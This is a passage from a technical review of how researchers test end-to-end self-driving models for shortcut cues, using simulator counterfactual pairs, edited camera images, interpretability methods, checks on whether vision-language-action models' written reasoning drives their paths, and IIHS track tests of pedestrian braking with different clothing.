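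The construction scenes are counterfactual pairs, which are two test cases that are identical except for one chosen detail. In the standard construction site in the CARLA simulator, a warning sign and a row of cones accompany an obstruction, and the car has to change lanes. Removing the main warning sign reduced TransFuser++'s score from 33.15 to zero. Removing the cones but leaving the sign reduced PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to zero. In both cases, the car still had to avoid the obstruction, but without the cue that had triggered the lane change.

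PlanT 2.0 had the exact position of every object, so poor vision cannot explain its failure, and the fault lay in how it made decisions. The two models also depended on different parts of the same scene, so a test that removed only the cones could have missed TransFuser++'s dependence on the sign. Developers who don't know which cue their model uses would have to test several.

In another scenario, a large wall stands across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the picture and detected a vehicle there. But the picture can't be the whole explanation, because a score of zero means that the models also failed at the one wall in five that had no road on it. To succeed, the car had to stop and wait 60 seconds until the wall disappeared, which the models had not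 learned to do from their training data.

TransFuser++ has lidar, which should detect a solid wall whatever is printed on it, but it also hit the wall. Other obstacles show two ways this can happen. In one example, the obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data, but the model did not mark it as an object. In another, the model detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. Lidar would therefore help with a green hat only if the system had learned in training to use the lidar data.

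SimLingo had particular trouble with pedestrians walking along its lane. Its score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it collided in 87% of these cases. The text it generated often mentioned a car or cyclist ahead that did not exist, apparently because the training descriptions contained many vehicles to follow and few groups of pedestrians.

These cases come from a small sample. The 17 classes share 100 pairs, about six each, and the team ran each model three times. The pairs also differ in what they isolate. For the walls, the blocked roads and the pedestrians in the lane, the ordinary route is the same street with nothing in the way. The 53.6% drop therefore comes from comparing a new task with driving along a clear road, and is weak evidence about the effect of any single detail.

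### Most irrelevant objects had little effect

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested learned models with misleading objects that the models should ignore. These were construction sites beside the road or in the opposite lane, crowds of pedestrians on the pavement, and pictures of a child or a red traffic light on advertisements and bus stops. The models mostly ignored them. TransFuser++ lost 2.2% and HiP-AD gained 4.1% (last row of the table).

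The pedestrian crowds are a fair test of whether a model has learned to react to any person near the road. It could easily learn this because pedestrians appear in current CARLA scenarios only when they matter to the task. A construction site beside the road is another familiar cue placed where it is irrelevant to the task. The good scores in these scenarios are evidence against the idea that any green object at a crossing would make a car start moving. In these experiments, failing to produce a new behaviour was a much larger problem than reacting to a distraction.

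PlanT 2.0 lost 13.7% and sometimes swerved around construction sites that were not in its way. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, probably because it was a small object where training scenes had cones. SimLingo prepared to change lanes beside a construction site but usually continued straight on. Both models drove about 10% slower when irrelevant objects were present.

The result is also inconclusive because the car was already moving on these routes and only had to keep going. The researchers observed that models tend to fall back on following the lane in unfamiliar situations. That habit would hurt a model at a blocked road but help it pass a crowd on the pavement, so the same weakness may partly explain both the bad score and the good one. A car waiting at a red light should stay still, so the green hat would cause an error only if it made the car start. The printed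 red light tests the opposite mistake, stopping for a signal that isn't real, but the published results give no separate score for it.

### When the whole scene looks different

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested how driving models handle a familiar task in unfamiliar surroundings. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recordings of real drives, and described each scene by five factors: rural or urban setting, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained models on one combination, such as a dry rural summer day with cars, and then tested them with one, two or three factors changed.

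The models chose steering and throttle from camera images. Each test lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or just under seven seconds. The car succeeded if it reached the end of the test without a failure such as colliding or leaving the road.

Moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night each reduced success by about 31% on average. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and light rain by about 7%. The direction of the change also mattered. Switching from night to day reduced success by 67%, more than twice the drop from day to night. Going from autumn to spring reduced it by 85%, and from summer to autumn by 10%. A developer therefore can't rank "season" or "lighting" as a risk without knowing which conditions the model was trained on.

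Adding the separate losses also did not predict the loss from changing two factors at once. Changing both the setting and the time of day caused a 28.6% loss, slightly less than changing either alone. The researchers suggest that street lighting may restore some of the edges that darkness hides. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together caused an 81% loss.

The success rate of a transformer network trained from scratch fell from 100% in the original conditions to 63% when one condition changed, 56% when two changed and 49% when three changed. A similar network's average success rate on out-of-distribution scenes fell from 57.2% to 49.2% when it received 16 consecutive frames instead of one.

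The choice of training data had effects that were hard to predict. The paper's headline figure is a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14, but the training season also changed from spring to summer. With summer recordings in both cases, the gain was 4.8 points. In another experiment, adding rural night drives to rural day drives raised success on urban daytime roads from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the new data contained no urban roads.

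### Do pretrained features help?

The largest improvement came from networks already trained on large, general image collections. Mallak and Maalouf took three of these networks, left them unchanged, and trained a small driving network on their outputs. Average success on out-of-distribution scenes rose from 57.2% to 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. With three factors changed, each version still succeeded at least 85% of the time.

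Pretrained features slowed the network's decisions. Without them, each decision took about 17 milliseconds. With DINO it took about 40 milliseconds, which might be fast enough for driving. With BLIP-2 it took about 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres.

The 88.5% average also hides a serious weakness. BLIP-2's version succeeded in 99.1% of tests on snowy rural roads and 84.8% on urban roads at night, but in only 60.6% on dry urban roads in summer daylight. That was the lowest rate among the 15 conditions in the paper's table, and robotaxis do much of their work in that setting.

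In Fail2Drive, pretraining on language and images did not reliably protect driving systems against unexpected situations. SimLingo did well on ordinary routes but lost 23.1% of its score on unexpected ones, while TransFuser++, which has no language model, lost 16.5%. Orion lost just 7.7%, but it scored only 52.5 on ordinary routes.

The two studies do not really contradict each other, because they tested the models on different tasks. In VISTA, the car had to stay on the road for a few seconds while the light, season or surroundings changed. General image features help with that because a road is still recognisable in snow. In Fail2Drive, many of the changes required a different action, such as stopping behind an obstacle that the model would normally have room to pass. Better features may help a model detect that hay bales block the road without making it wait.

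The comparisons also differed in how well they isolated the cause of a result. Mallak and Maalouf kept the driving network the same and changed only the features, so they could attribute the gain to the features. Fail2Drive compared finished systems that differ in their sensors, training data and design, and any of these could explain SimLingo's larger drop. Language itself probably does not explain the disagreement, because CLIP and BLIP-2 also learned from images paired with text.

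In the green hat example, good general features could plausibly help a model tell clothing from a traffic light. They would help less if the model had learned to associate green near the crossing with setting off, since it could recognise the hat perfectly and still use its colour. The VISTA experiments included no task that required obeying a traffic light, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

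### Red lights and misleading pedestrians

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) deliberately associated pedestrians with traffic lights. They trained their models by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Pedestrians crossed the road only when the light was green during training, but crossed when it was red in the test.

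The researchers scaled the results so that a standard learning method scored 1.00 in training conditions. After the switch, the pedestrian association lowered the method's score to 0.81, its smallest loss in the study's eight tasks. In another driving task, where a nearby vehicle changed from aggressive to cautious driving, the method's score fell to 0.13.

Two methods that add random noise during training, a common way to make models more robust, scored 0.47 and 0.60 after the switch, worse than the standard method. Small random changes to the inputs leave the association between pedestrians and lights mostly intact. Ding and colleagues broke such associations directly. Their program replaces one input in a training example with the value from another example that differs strongly in that input but is otherwise similar. A second model, which learns which inputs affect which outcomes, then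 predicts what would happen next. The driving model trained on the resulting mixture of data scored 0.96 before the switch and 1.04 after it.

The researchers acknowledge that swapping values can also break relationships the car needs. Randomly swapping the colour of the light could weaken the link between red and waiting, so the program depends on the second model to predict the consequences correctly. The inputs in this task were 12 numbers describing the scene. In a camera image, no single number stands for "green hat", so the program would first have to separate the hat from everything else. The test measured reward, not how often the car hit a pedestrian or ran a red light.

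In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four end-to-end research models: InterFuser, MILE, LMDrive and Transfuser, which is from the same family as the TransFuser that Jaeger and colleagues studied. They designed critical situations in which a safe choice should still exist, so that a failure could be attributed to the model rather than to an impossible test.

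At traffic lights, each test began at the moment when green changed to yellow. Yellow lasted three seconds, followed by two seconds in which every direction had red. Let AT(v, x) be the time a car needs to cover x metres when it accelerates from speed v. A car x metres from a junction 20 metres wide can safely continue if

AT(v, x) ≤ 3 seconds and AT(v, x + 20) ≤ 5 seconds,

provided that there is also room to stop on the far side. The first condition gets the car into the junction before red, and the second gets it out before the cross traffic has green. It can safely stop if its braking distance is no more than x.

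InterFuser and MILE crossed safely in most of these tests. However, both also drove through a light that was already red, so their good results at yellow may have come from a simple policy of crossing whatever the light showed. LMDrive also drove through a constant red light. Transfuser always waited, but its top speed of 4 metres per second was too low to clear the junction in time, so the test could not show whether it would have chosen correctly if it had been fast enough to cross.

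On longer drives along four sets of ordinary CARLA routes, InterFuser committed between 0.11 and 0.69 traffic-light violations per kilometre. It usually stopped for red lights, but in the middle of the road instead of at the entrance to the junction, and then waited through several cycles. MILE reached 1.71 violations per kilometre and LMDrive 2.89, while Transfuser never exceeded 0.21. Most violations occurred when the light had been red for some time, so late decisions at yellow were not the main cause.

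An experiment that tests whether a green hat makes a car drive off at a red light also needs a trial at the same light without the hat. The hat can explain the error only if the car waits in that trial, since MILE or LMDrive could drive off on red for unrelated reasons.

Simulator results can also vary by chance. Li and colleagues ran every test five times because the CARLA simulator can produce different sensor data from the same starting state. In one merging test, the driving system InterFuser produced four different outcomes in five runs, including safe driving and a collision. One run with an unexpected feature, such as a hat, and one without it could differ by chance alone, so both versions need many repeats.

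The team compared its results with earlier tests of four modular systems. At traffic lights, three of the modular systems could both stop and continue safely, as the situation required, but none of the four end-to-end models did both. The modular systems also had serious faults, particularly at yield signs. The comparison covered only four systems of each design, and the end-to-end models never exceeded 23 km/h, so it is better evidence about these eight systems than about the two designs in general.

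### Realism and commercial systems

CARLA's images are only roughly realistic and its set of objects and scenarios is small, so some of the shortcuts seen in Fail2Drive may come from the simulator. A model trained on thousands of examples of one standard layout of cones and signs can do well in training without learning what a construction site is, whereas a fleet on public roads records many messier layouts. The 22.8% drop therefore can't be used to estimate how often real cars would fail.

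Poor graphics do not explain every failure in simulation. PlanT 2.0 received no images, and it still drove into the obstruction when the cones were missing. Its failure may reflect CARLA's narrow choice of scenes, but perfect graphics would not have prevented it. VISTA has more realistic images because it starts from real recordings, but its tests were short and covered few of the decisions a car has to make in traffic.

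Gerstenecker and colleagues call success in CARLA a necessary but not sufficient condition for success on the road. Its necessity is debatable for a system trained only on real images, which could fail in CARLA because rendered streets differ from its training data, yet drive well on real roads. Conversely, in a hypothetical case, a hat that seems harmless in CARLA could cause errors with a real camera in low sun, because a simulator only approximates how a lens and sensor respond to glare.

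None of these experiments tested the software in a commercial robotaxi or driver-assistance product. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla have far more driving data than these research teams, and some use maps of traffic lights or a second system to check the planned path. Their systems may therefore avoid the faults found in CARLA or still have some of them, and tests on research models can't show which.

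None of the studies put a green object beside a red light, either. Fail2Drive's tools let users place any available object in a scene, so this experiment would be fairly easy to build for a model that drives in CARLA. For a model trained on real roads, researchers can avoid rendered graphics by editing real camera images, but they usually have to give up closed-loop testing.

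## Tests that change one detail in a camera image

Engineers can avoid using a simulator's graphics by editing a real photograph. For example, they can take a camera image of a junction where the light is red and a pedestrian in a grey hat stands at the kerb, recolour the hat green, and run the driving model on both versions. The two images form a counterfactual pair, like the paired routes in Fail2Drive, except that the car never moves. If the model plans to wait in the first image and go in the second, the edit changed the decision, but engineers need more evidence to show that the hat's colour was responsible.

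### Tolerances, flip rates and control edits

Let x be an image, f(x) the path that the model plans from it, and e an edit. If the edit should not matter, the two paths should stay close together:

distance(f(x), f(e(x))) < τ

Engineers set a tolerance, τ, because a car can safely follow slightly different paths through the same scene. An edit that should matter, such as changing the traffic light for the car's lane from red to green, should change the path by more than τ and in the right direction.

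For a waiting car, it is simpler to compare decisions. Let D be "go" if the planned path crosses the stop line within the next five seconds, and "wait" if it doesn't. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which an irrelevant edit alters the decision:

flip rate = (number of pairs where D(f(x)) ≠ D(f(e(x)))) / (number of pairs)

A low flip rate can be misleading. A model that ignored the camera would have a flip rate of zero, so the test also needs edits that should change the plan.

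A high flip rate can also be misleading. Editing software may blur the edge of the hat, smooth its texture or shift the colours around it, and a network can react to these traces. A control edit reveals this by changing the same pixels by the same amount, but to a colour that means nothing in traffic, such as purple. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 waiting scenes, the green hat changes the decision in 30 and the purple hat in 24, including 20 scenes where both do. The flip rate for green is 3%, but green alone changed the decision in 10 scenes and purple alone in 4. The colour therefore accounts for a difference of about 6 scenes, or 0.6%, and whether that is more than chance depends on the number of pairs.

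Some models also choose their path partly at random, so the decision can change even when the image is unchanged. Engineers can fix the random seed, or first run each original image several times to measure this variation.

| Edit to the image of a waiting car | Correct plan | What a wrong plan would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Grey hat becomes green | Wait | The model uses the colour, or reacts to traces of editing |
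| Grey hat becomes purple | Wait | The model reacts to traces of editing or to any bright hat |
| A parked van becomes the same green | Wait | Green affects the plan wherever it appears |
| The car's red light becomes green | Go | The model misses the light, or relies on something else |

### From artificial fog to traffic lights

Software engineers used this kind of test, called metamorphic testing, long before they applied it to learned driving systems. Chen, Cheung and Yiu described it in a 1998 technical report. It is useful when nobody has a list of correct answers. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the example of a program that computes sines. An engineer who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that the program's answers for 0.7 and −0.7 are equal and opposite. The engineer specifies a change to the input and how the output should change as a result. For the green hat, the output should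 stay the same.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the method to three networks that had done well in a public self-driving contest organised by Udacity. The networks predicted steering angles from camera images and did not control the brakes or throttle. The team blurred, brightened, shifted and rotated the images or added fog and rain, on the assumption that the correct angle would barely change. Their tool reported an error if

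(human driver's angle − predicted angle)² > λ × MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ sets the tolerance.

With the tolerance λ set to 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors, but the count depends heavily on λ. For simple edits such as blurring and brightening, it fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. One network in artificial fog produced 4,112 of the 6,339 errors. When the researchers checked the reports by hand, they found 130 false alarms in which the steering was safe.

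The formula also compares the prediction with the human driver's angle, not with the network's prediction for the original image. A network that was already far off can therefore fail the test even if the edit had no effect. Since fog covers the whole picture, a failure in fog doesn't show which cue the network was using.

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested traffic-light detectors against two rules. Adding weather or camera effects, such as snow, lens flare or motion blur, should not change the detected lights. Editing the lights should change the output to match, so if a red light is turned green, the detector should find a green light in the same place.

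To recolour a light, their tool cuts out the signal, changes its hue, turns it upside down and pastes it back. It turns the signal over because red is at the top of a vertical traffic light, so the lit lamp's position also indicates its colour. If the tool changed only the colour, the two cues would conflict, and a detector that still reported red might be using the position. A red-to-green edit in the hat test also needs to change the lit lamp's position.

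Lu and colleagues applied 12 kinds of edit to two public collections with about 46,500 images in total and tested four widely used traffic-light detectors. Average accuracy fell by 39.8%. The largest drop, 63.9%, came from turning vertical signals horizontal and horizontal signals vertical, a difference that Waymo's engineers prepared for in Austin. Motion blur reduced accuracy by 63.5%, and making the lights smaller reduced it by 17.1%.

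These percentages are based on mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that depends on finding each light, labelling its state correctly and drawing an accurate box around it. A detector loses points for a badly placed box even if it gets the colour right, so the percentages are not rates of misread lights. The paper gives examples of the types of error but doesn't count how often they occur. In the examples closest to the green hat, a detector marked a car's rear light as a traffic light after a weather or camera edit. None of the 12 edits added a coloured object that was not a light.

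Two people inspected the edited images from the larger collection and judged an average of 27.9% to be unnatural. Many of the unnatural snow and fog images hid the lights so completely that a person couldn't see them either, so a detector that missed them was not making an error. With the unnatural images removed, the detectors' accuracy fell less.

Adding edited images to the training data raised accuracy on edited test images by 67.5% and left accuracy on the originals about the same. However, the same software edited the training and test images, so the detectors may partly have learned to cope with that software's style of fog or blur. Training a model on images with recoloured hats could have the same drawback, so a fair test would need hats recoloured with different software or hats from real photographs.

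### Searching for an edit that changes the decision

In the tests so far, someone has to think of the edit first. Counterfactual explanation methods instead start from the system's decision and search for a small, realistic change to the image that reverses it. They could in principle find a cue that no engineer had suspected.

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, used this approach on a network that classified street images as "move forward" or "stop". One part of their system divides the image into regions such as road, car, building and traffic light. Another describes the appearance of each type of region with a list of numbers, z, and a generator, G, turns the region map S and those numbers back into an image. The search then adjusts z to minimise

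L(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ × ‖z − z₀‖²

M is the classifier, y is the opposite decision, and z₀ describes the original image. The first term shrinks as the classifier's output gets closer to the opposite decision, and the second grows as the image gets further from the original. Users can restrict the search to one type of region. For example, they can test whether buildings affect the decision by letting only the numbers that describe buildings change.

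That search produced the published result closest to the green hat. Green gleams on the fronts of buildings made the classifier switch to "move forward", and red gleams made it switch to "stop". The classifier therefore responded to traffic-light colours where there was no traffic light.

The study is much weaker evidence about driving systems. The classifier chose between two labels and did not plan a path, and the researchers showed examples without measuring how often an ordinary green reflection would change the decision. The search succeeded on more than 99.5% of images, but it optimises each edit against the classifier, so it can find weaknesses that real streets rarely trigger. The generator also reproduces the original image imperfectly, which leaves small differences outside the chosen region. A useful control is to run the classifier on the reproduced image before adding the reflection.

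*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made that reproduction step stricter by penalising differences between the classifier's internal responses to the original and reproduced images. Its generator represents a scene as 40 movable patches, each with a position, size, shape and style, so the search can move or add a car as well as change its appearance. The earlier method kept the layout fixed. In one case, adding another vehicle with its brake lights on changed the classifier's output to "stop", although the car directly ahead had not done so.

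They also tested whether such edits help people notice a fault. They trained a "turn right" classifier whose decisions wrongly depended on cars on the left, and showed 40 people its decisions on a series of images. Half also saw an edited version of each image that reversed the decision. In this group, 65% mentioned the left side when describing how the classifier worked, compared with none of the others. This group also predicted the classifier's decisions on new images correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. The edits helped, but about a third of the people who saw them still missed the fault.

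It is hard to change only one thing in a street scene with other methods. In an example from *SAFE* (2023), the edit that changed the decision from "stop" to "go" faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and replaced a street sign with a green traffic light. Any one of these changes might have been enough to reverse the decision. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that its method altered most of the image in driving scenes and reversed the decision only 81.8% of the time.

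These methods would have difficulty changing a hat on its own because it is small and part of a larger object. A generator with 40 patches might assign the whole pedestrian to one patch, so the search would change the coat and hat together. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a driving model by recolouring a pedestrian's clothes. The gleams on buildings make the experiment worth doing, but they don't show what the result would be.

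### 615 edited street scenes

Newer image editors can follow written instructions, which makes it practical to edit hundreds of scenes in specific ways. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues used such an editor to test a planner they had built and trained on Waymo's public recordings of rare situations. The planner receives an image from the front camera, the car's motion over the previous four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and selects the one with the best predicted score.

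The team processed 1,000 scenes. An object detector listed what was in each image, a vision-language model proposed at most one suitable edit, and the editor carried it out. This produced 615 edited scenes. The edits turned a green light red in 193 scenes and a red light green in 95, added a pedestrian in 145, and added a stop sign in 46. The remaining 136 scenes had other changes, such as adding a traffic light or removing a stop sign. The past motion and route instruction stayed the same, so any change in the plan came from the image.

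In the published examples, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign shortened the path, and turning a red light green lengthened it. The paper doesn't report how often the plan changed across the 615 scenes. It also doesn't report how often irrelevant details changed the plan, because only lights, stop signs and pedestrians could be edited.

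Some edits failed in ways that would matter for the hat test. In one, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it put a pedestrian on the pavement, away from the car's path. Gagvani and colleagues listed this as a failure because they wanted edits that affect driving, but a test for irrelevant cues would need many pedestrians like this. In a third, the editor added a clear stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter, which may be a problem with the planner and not the editor.

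The researchers also examined what happened inside the planner. It summarises each situation in 384 numbers, and one number may reflect several things at once. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the summary into 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at a time. They hoped each feature would correspond to something recognisable, such as a red light. Edits to the lights strongly changed a small set of features.

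A feature that responds to a red light may still have little influence on the brakes. To check, the team amplified individual features, mainly those that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, and measured the effect on planned braking. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. Finding a "red light" feature is therefore poor evidence that the planner will stop.

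In one of the paper's examples, the planner made an error similar to the one in the green hat scene, but without a hat. From a turning lane at a red light, it chose a path that accelerated into the junction. A small additional network, trained on the features to correct the scores of the 50 paths, selected standing still instead. The planner had generated a safe path but ranked it too low. Across the test data, the correction reduced the average path error by 3.44%.

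### How much the car's past motion matters

A model can do well in open-loop tests without using much information about the road. Earlier studies cited by Gagvani and colleagues found that the car's past motion alone was enough for high scores on such benchmarks. This works because the next few seconds of a recording usually resemble the last few. Relying on past motion in this way is called the ego-motion shortcut ("ego" is the field's term for the car itself). It is related to the inertia problem that kept simulated cars from moving off at green lights.

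To measure its effect on their planner, the team combined each of 9,000 images with three route instructions and two artificial histories, one in which the car had been standing still and one in which it had been driving at a steady 5.96 metres per second (about 21 km/h). They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
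| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Instruction combined with past motion | 16.9% |
| Image combined with instruction | 7.2% |
| Image combined with past motion | 6.9% |
| All three combined | 4.4% |

The combined rows are interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a red light might change the features more when the car is moving than when it is stopped. The three interactions that involve the image account for 18.5% of the variation, and the image's direct effect accounts for another 14.3%. The image therefore plays a part in about a third of the variation, so the features do more than copy the past motion and the route. The other two thirds of the variation does not depend on the image.

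That does not mean that past motion determines a quarter of the planner's actions, because the analysis measured variation in internal features, which can vary a lot without changing the path. The shares also depend on the inputs that the researchers chose. A history at motorway speed would probably have increased the share for past motion, and many of the combinations were artificial, such as an image from a moving car with a history of standing still. Some dependence on motion is also correct, since any sensible path has to start from the car's current speed.

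The 14.3% also does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the rest of the image. It covers everything that differs between images, including road layout, weather and pedestrians' clothing. In the green hat test, the route and past motion are the same for both images, so the hat's whole effect would count as an effect of the image, however small the image's overall share.

The ego-motion shortcut could still make an unsafe model pass that test. If a history of standing still is enough to make the model plan no movement, recolouring the hat will have no effect. Changing the light from red to green would expose the shortcut, because the model would still plan to stay still. Testers could also repeat each pair with a history in which the car has just begun to creep forward, since a model that waits when the car is stationary might behave differently once the car is rolling.

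### Whether the written reasoning controls the path

A VLA offers another way to look for the error, because its text may mention what it is responding to. There is also a reasonable argument that generating the text improves driving in rare scenes. No fleet has recorded many green hats at red lights, but a model trained on large amounts of general text and images has plenty of information about hats. If it first generates "the pedestrian is wearing a green hat and the light is red", the planner can respond to a familiar situation, a red light, instead of an unfamiliar picture. NVIDIA designed Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5, with such rare situations in mind. Karnik and colleagues reduced collisions by correcting a model's text, which supports the argument, at least for difficult simulated clips.

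The benefit depends on whether the path follows the text. Manalu and colleagues edited the text of four VLAs: Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA, Orion and Alpamayo-R1. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, reversed the decision in it, or inserted a decision from another scene.

Their controls deal with the same problem as the purple hat. A model may react to any change of wording, so for every scene they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

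effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked. The table gives the average movement in metres, with the effect of the paraphrase subtracted in the two text columns. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes.

| Model and data | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
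|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| Orion, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and Orion, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path 15.65% as much, on average, as blanking the cameras did, while edits that changed the meaning moved it 3.26% as much. Rewriting Orion's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Orion's design may explain this, because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model rather than its words.

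The two Alpamayo models responded more to the meaning of the text, but not consistently. Reversing the decision moved Alpamayo-R1's path by about 15% of the camera effect, while inserting a decision from another scene moved it by only about 2%. All three kinds of changed decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path, by 14% to 19% of the camera effect. Removing the text had little effect on Alpamayo 1.5, so it could apparently plan much the same path without written reasoning.

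These numbers measure how far the path moved, not whether it became more or less safe. A half-metre shift may not matter on an open road, but it could take a waiting car over the stop line. Still, if the text mainly determined the path, reversing the text should have moved the path much further than it did.

### When the words and the path agree

The researchers also checked whether each model's path went to the side stated in its unedited text. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-R1's did in only 59 of 121, about the same as the chance-level result for Alpamayo 1.5.

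AutoVLA's result is less reassuring than it looks because its path had hardly changed when the researchers rewrote the decision. The text and the path probably agree because both come from the same images and driving instructions, not because either controls the other. If a green hat affected the path without affecting the text, the text could remain correct while the car moved off.

The Alpamayo results may look worse than they are because the test recorded which side of the car's starting direction the path ended on. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many were full turns. By contrast, the Alpamayo models often generate text describing a small "nudge" around an obstacle. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of its starting direction. Measuring the path against the centre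 of the lane would avoid this problem.

In a further experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images and let the models generate new text. They removed the object named in a model's text as the reason for its action, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They discarded scenes where some trace remained, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's rear lights. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which shows that the text depends on the images.

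The planned path did not always change when the generated text did. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first generated text about nudging right because a truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the edited images, it generated text about nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same. The paper does not report how common such cases were.

Manalu and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Planning stayed good without the reasoning, and even without the images, but got worse when the researchers removed other information that the models received as text. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of planning, not a cause of it. That conclusion is too strong for Alpamayo 1.5, since changing its text did move the path somewhat.

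In the green hat test, a model could describe the traffic light correctly and still plan a path that crosses the stop line, so engineers should score the path itself and record the text separately.

### What a still image leaves out

Many driving models use several frames and cameras, which makes a realistic edit harder. One of the networks that Tian and colleagues tested received the differences between three consecutive images. If an editor turned a hat green in only the last image, the network would receive a sudden green flash, which looks more like a changing traffic light than a hat does. The editor therefore has to make the hat the same green in every frame and from every camera. For their object removals, Manalu and colleagues needed 1,332 outlines to cover 157 objects in the Alpamayo 1.5 scenes, more than eight per object.

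If a car also has lidar and engineers insert a pedestrian into the camera image but not the lidar data, the two sets of data conflict, and the model may respond to the conflict. Recolouring a hat that is already there mostly avoids this problem because the hat's shape and position do not change.

An open-loop test also can't show what would happen if the car followed a wrong plan. Suppose the hat makes the model plan to accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared, and the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. If the error lasts for one plan, the car moves less than a centimetre before it can correct itself. If it lasts for two seconds, the car moves three metres and may be over the line. The flip rate for single images is the same in both cases. Testing a sequence of frames would show whether the error lasts, but the recorded images would still come from a car that stayed where it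 was.

In real driving, the car's first small movement would change the model's next input. A model that relies heavily on the car's own motion as a shortcut might then keep going, or the new view might make the red light clearer, causing the car to brake at once. Tests on edited photographs can't show which would happen, however many pairs they include.

The edit also happens after the camera captures the image, so software can give every pixel of the hat exactly the chosen green. A real hat has folds and shadows, and its colour in the image depends on the fabric, the sunlight and the camera's exposure. A model's output could therefore change in response to a real hat but not the edited one, or the reverse.

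## Tests with real clothing, signs and printed objects

Track tests use real cloth, real headlights and a complete car, so they avoid the artefacts of edited images. The best-known track test involving clothing comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested whether a pedestrian's clothes affect automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

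### Clothes that changed the braking

The cars, a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy moving across a pedestrian crossing at night. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The researchers ran each of the 26 conditions up to three times per car, stopping early if the first results agreed, for a total of 167 runs.

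The Subaru hit the dummy in one of 53 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of 59. The table shows how much the Honda and Mazda slowed on average with low beams, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). An average below 100% means the car hit the dummy at least once.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
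|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Reflective strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the strips were used. With 20 lux of lighting, the Mazda reduced its speed by 84% for black clothing alone, but did not slow when the strips were added. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a whole person. This is a guess, because they tested the cars without examining the software.

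They also warn that standard test dummies may encourage carmakers to design detection too narrowly. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating at night in the institute's usual test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, but that result did not carry over to other outfits.

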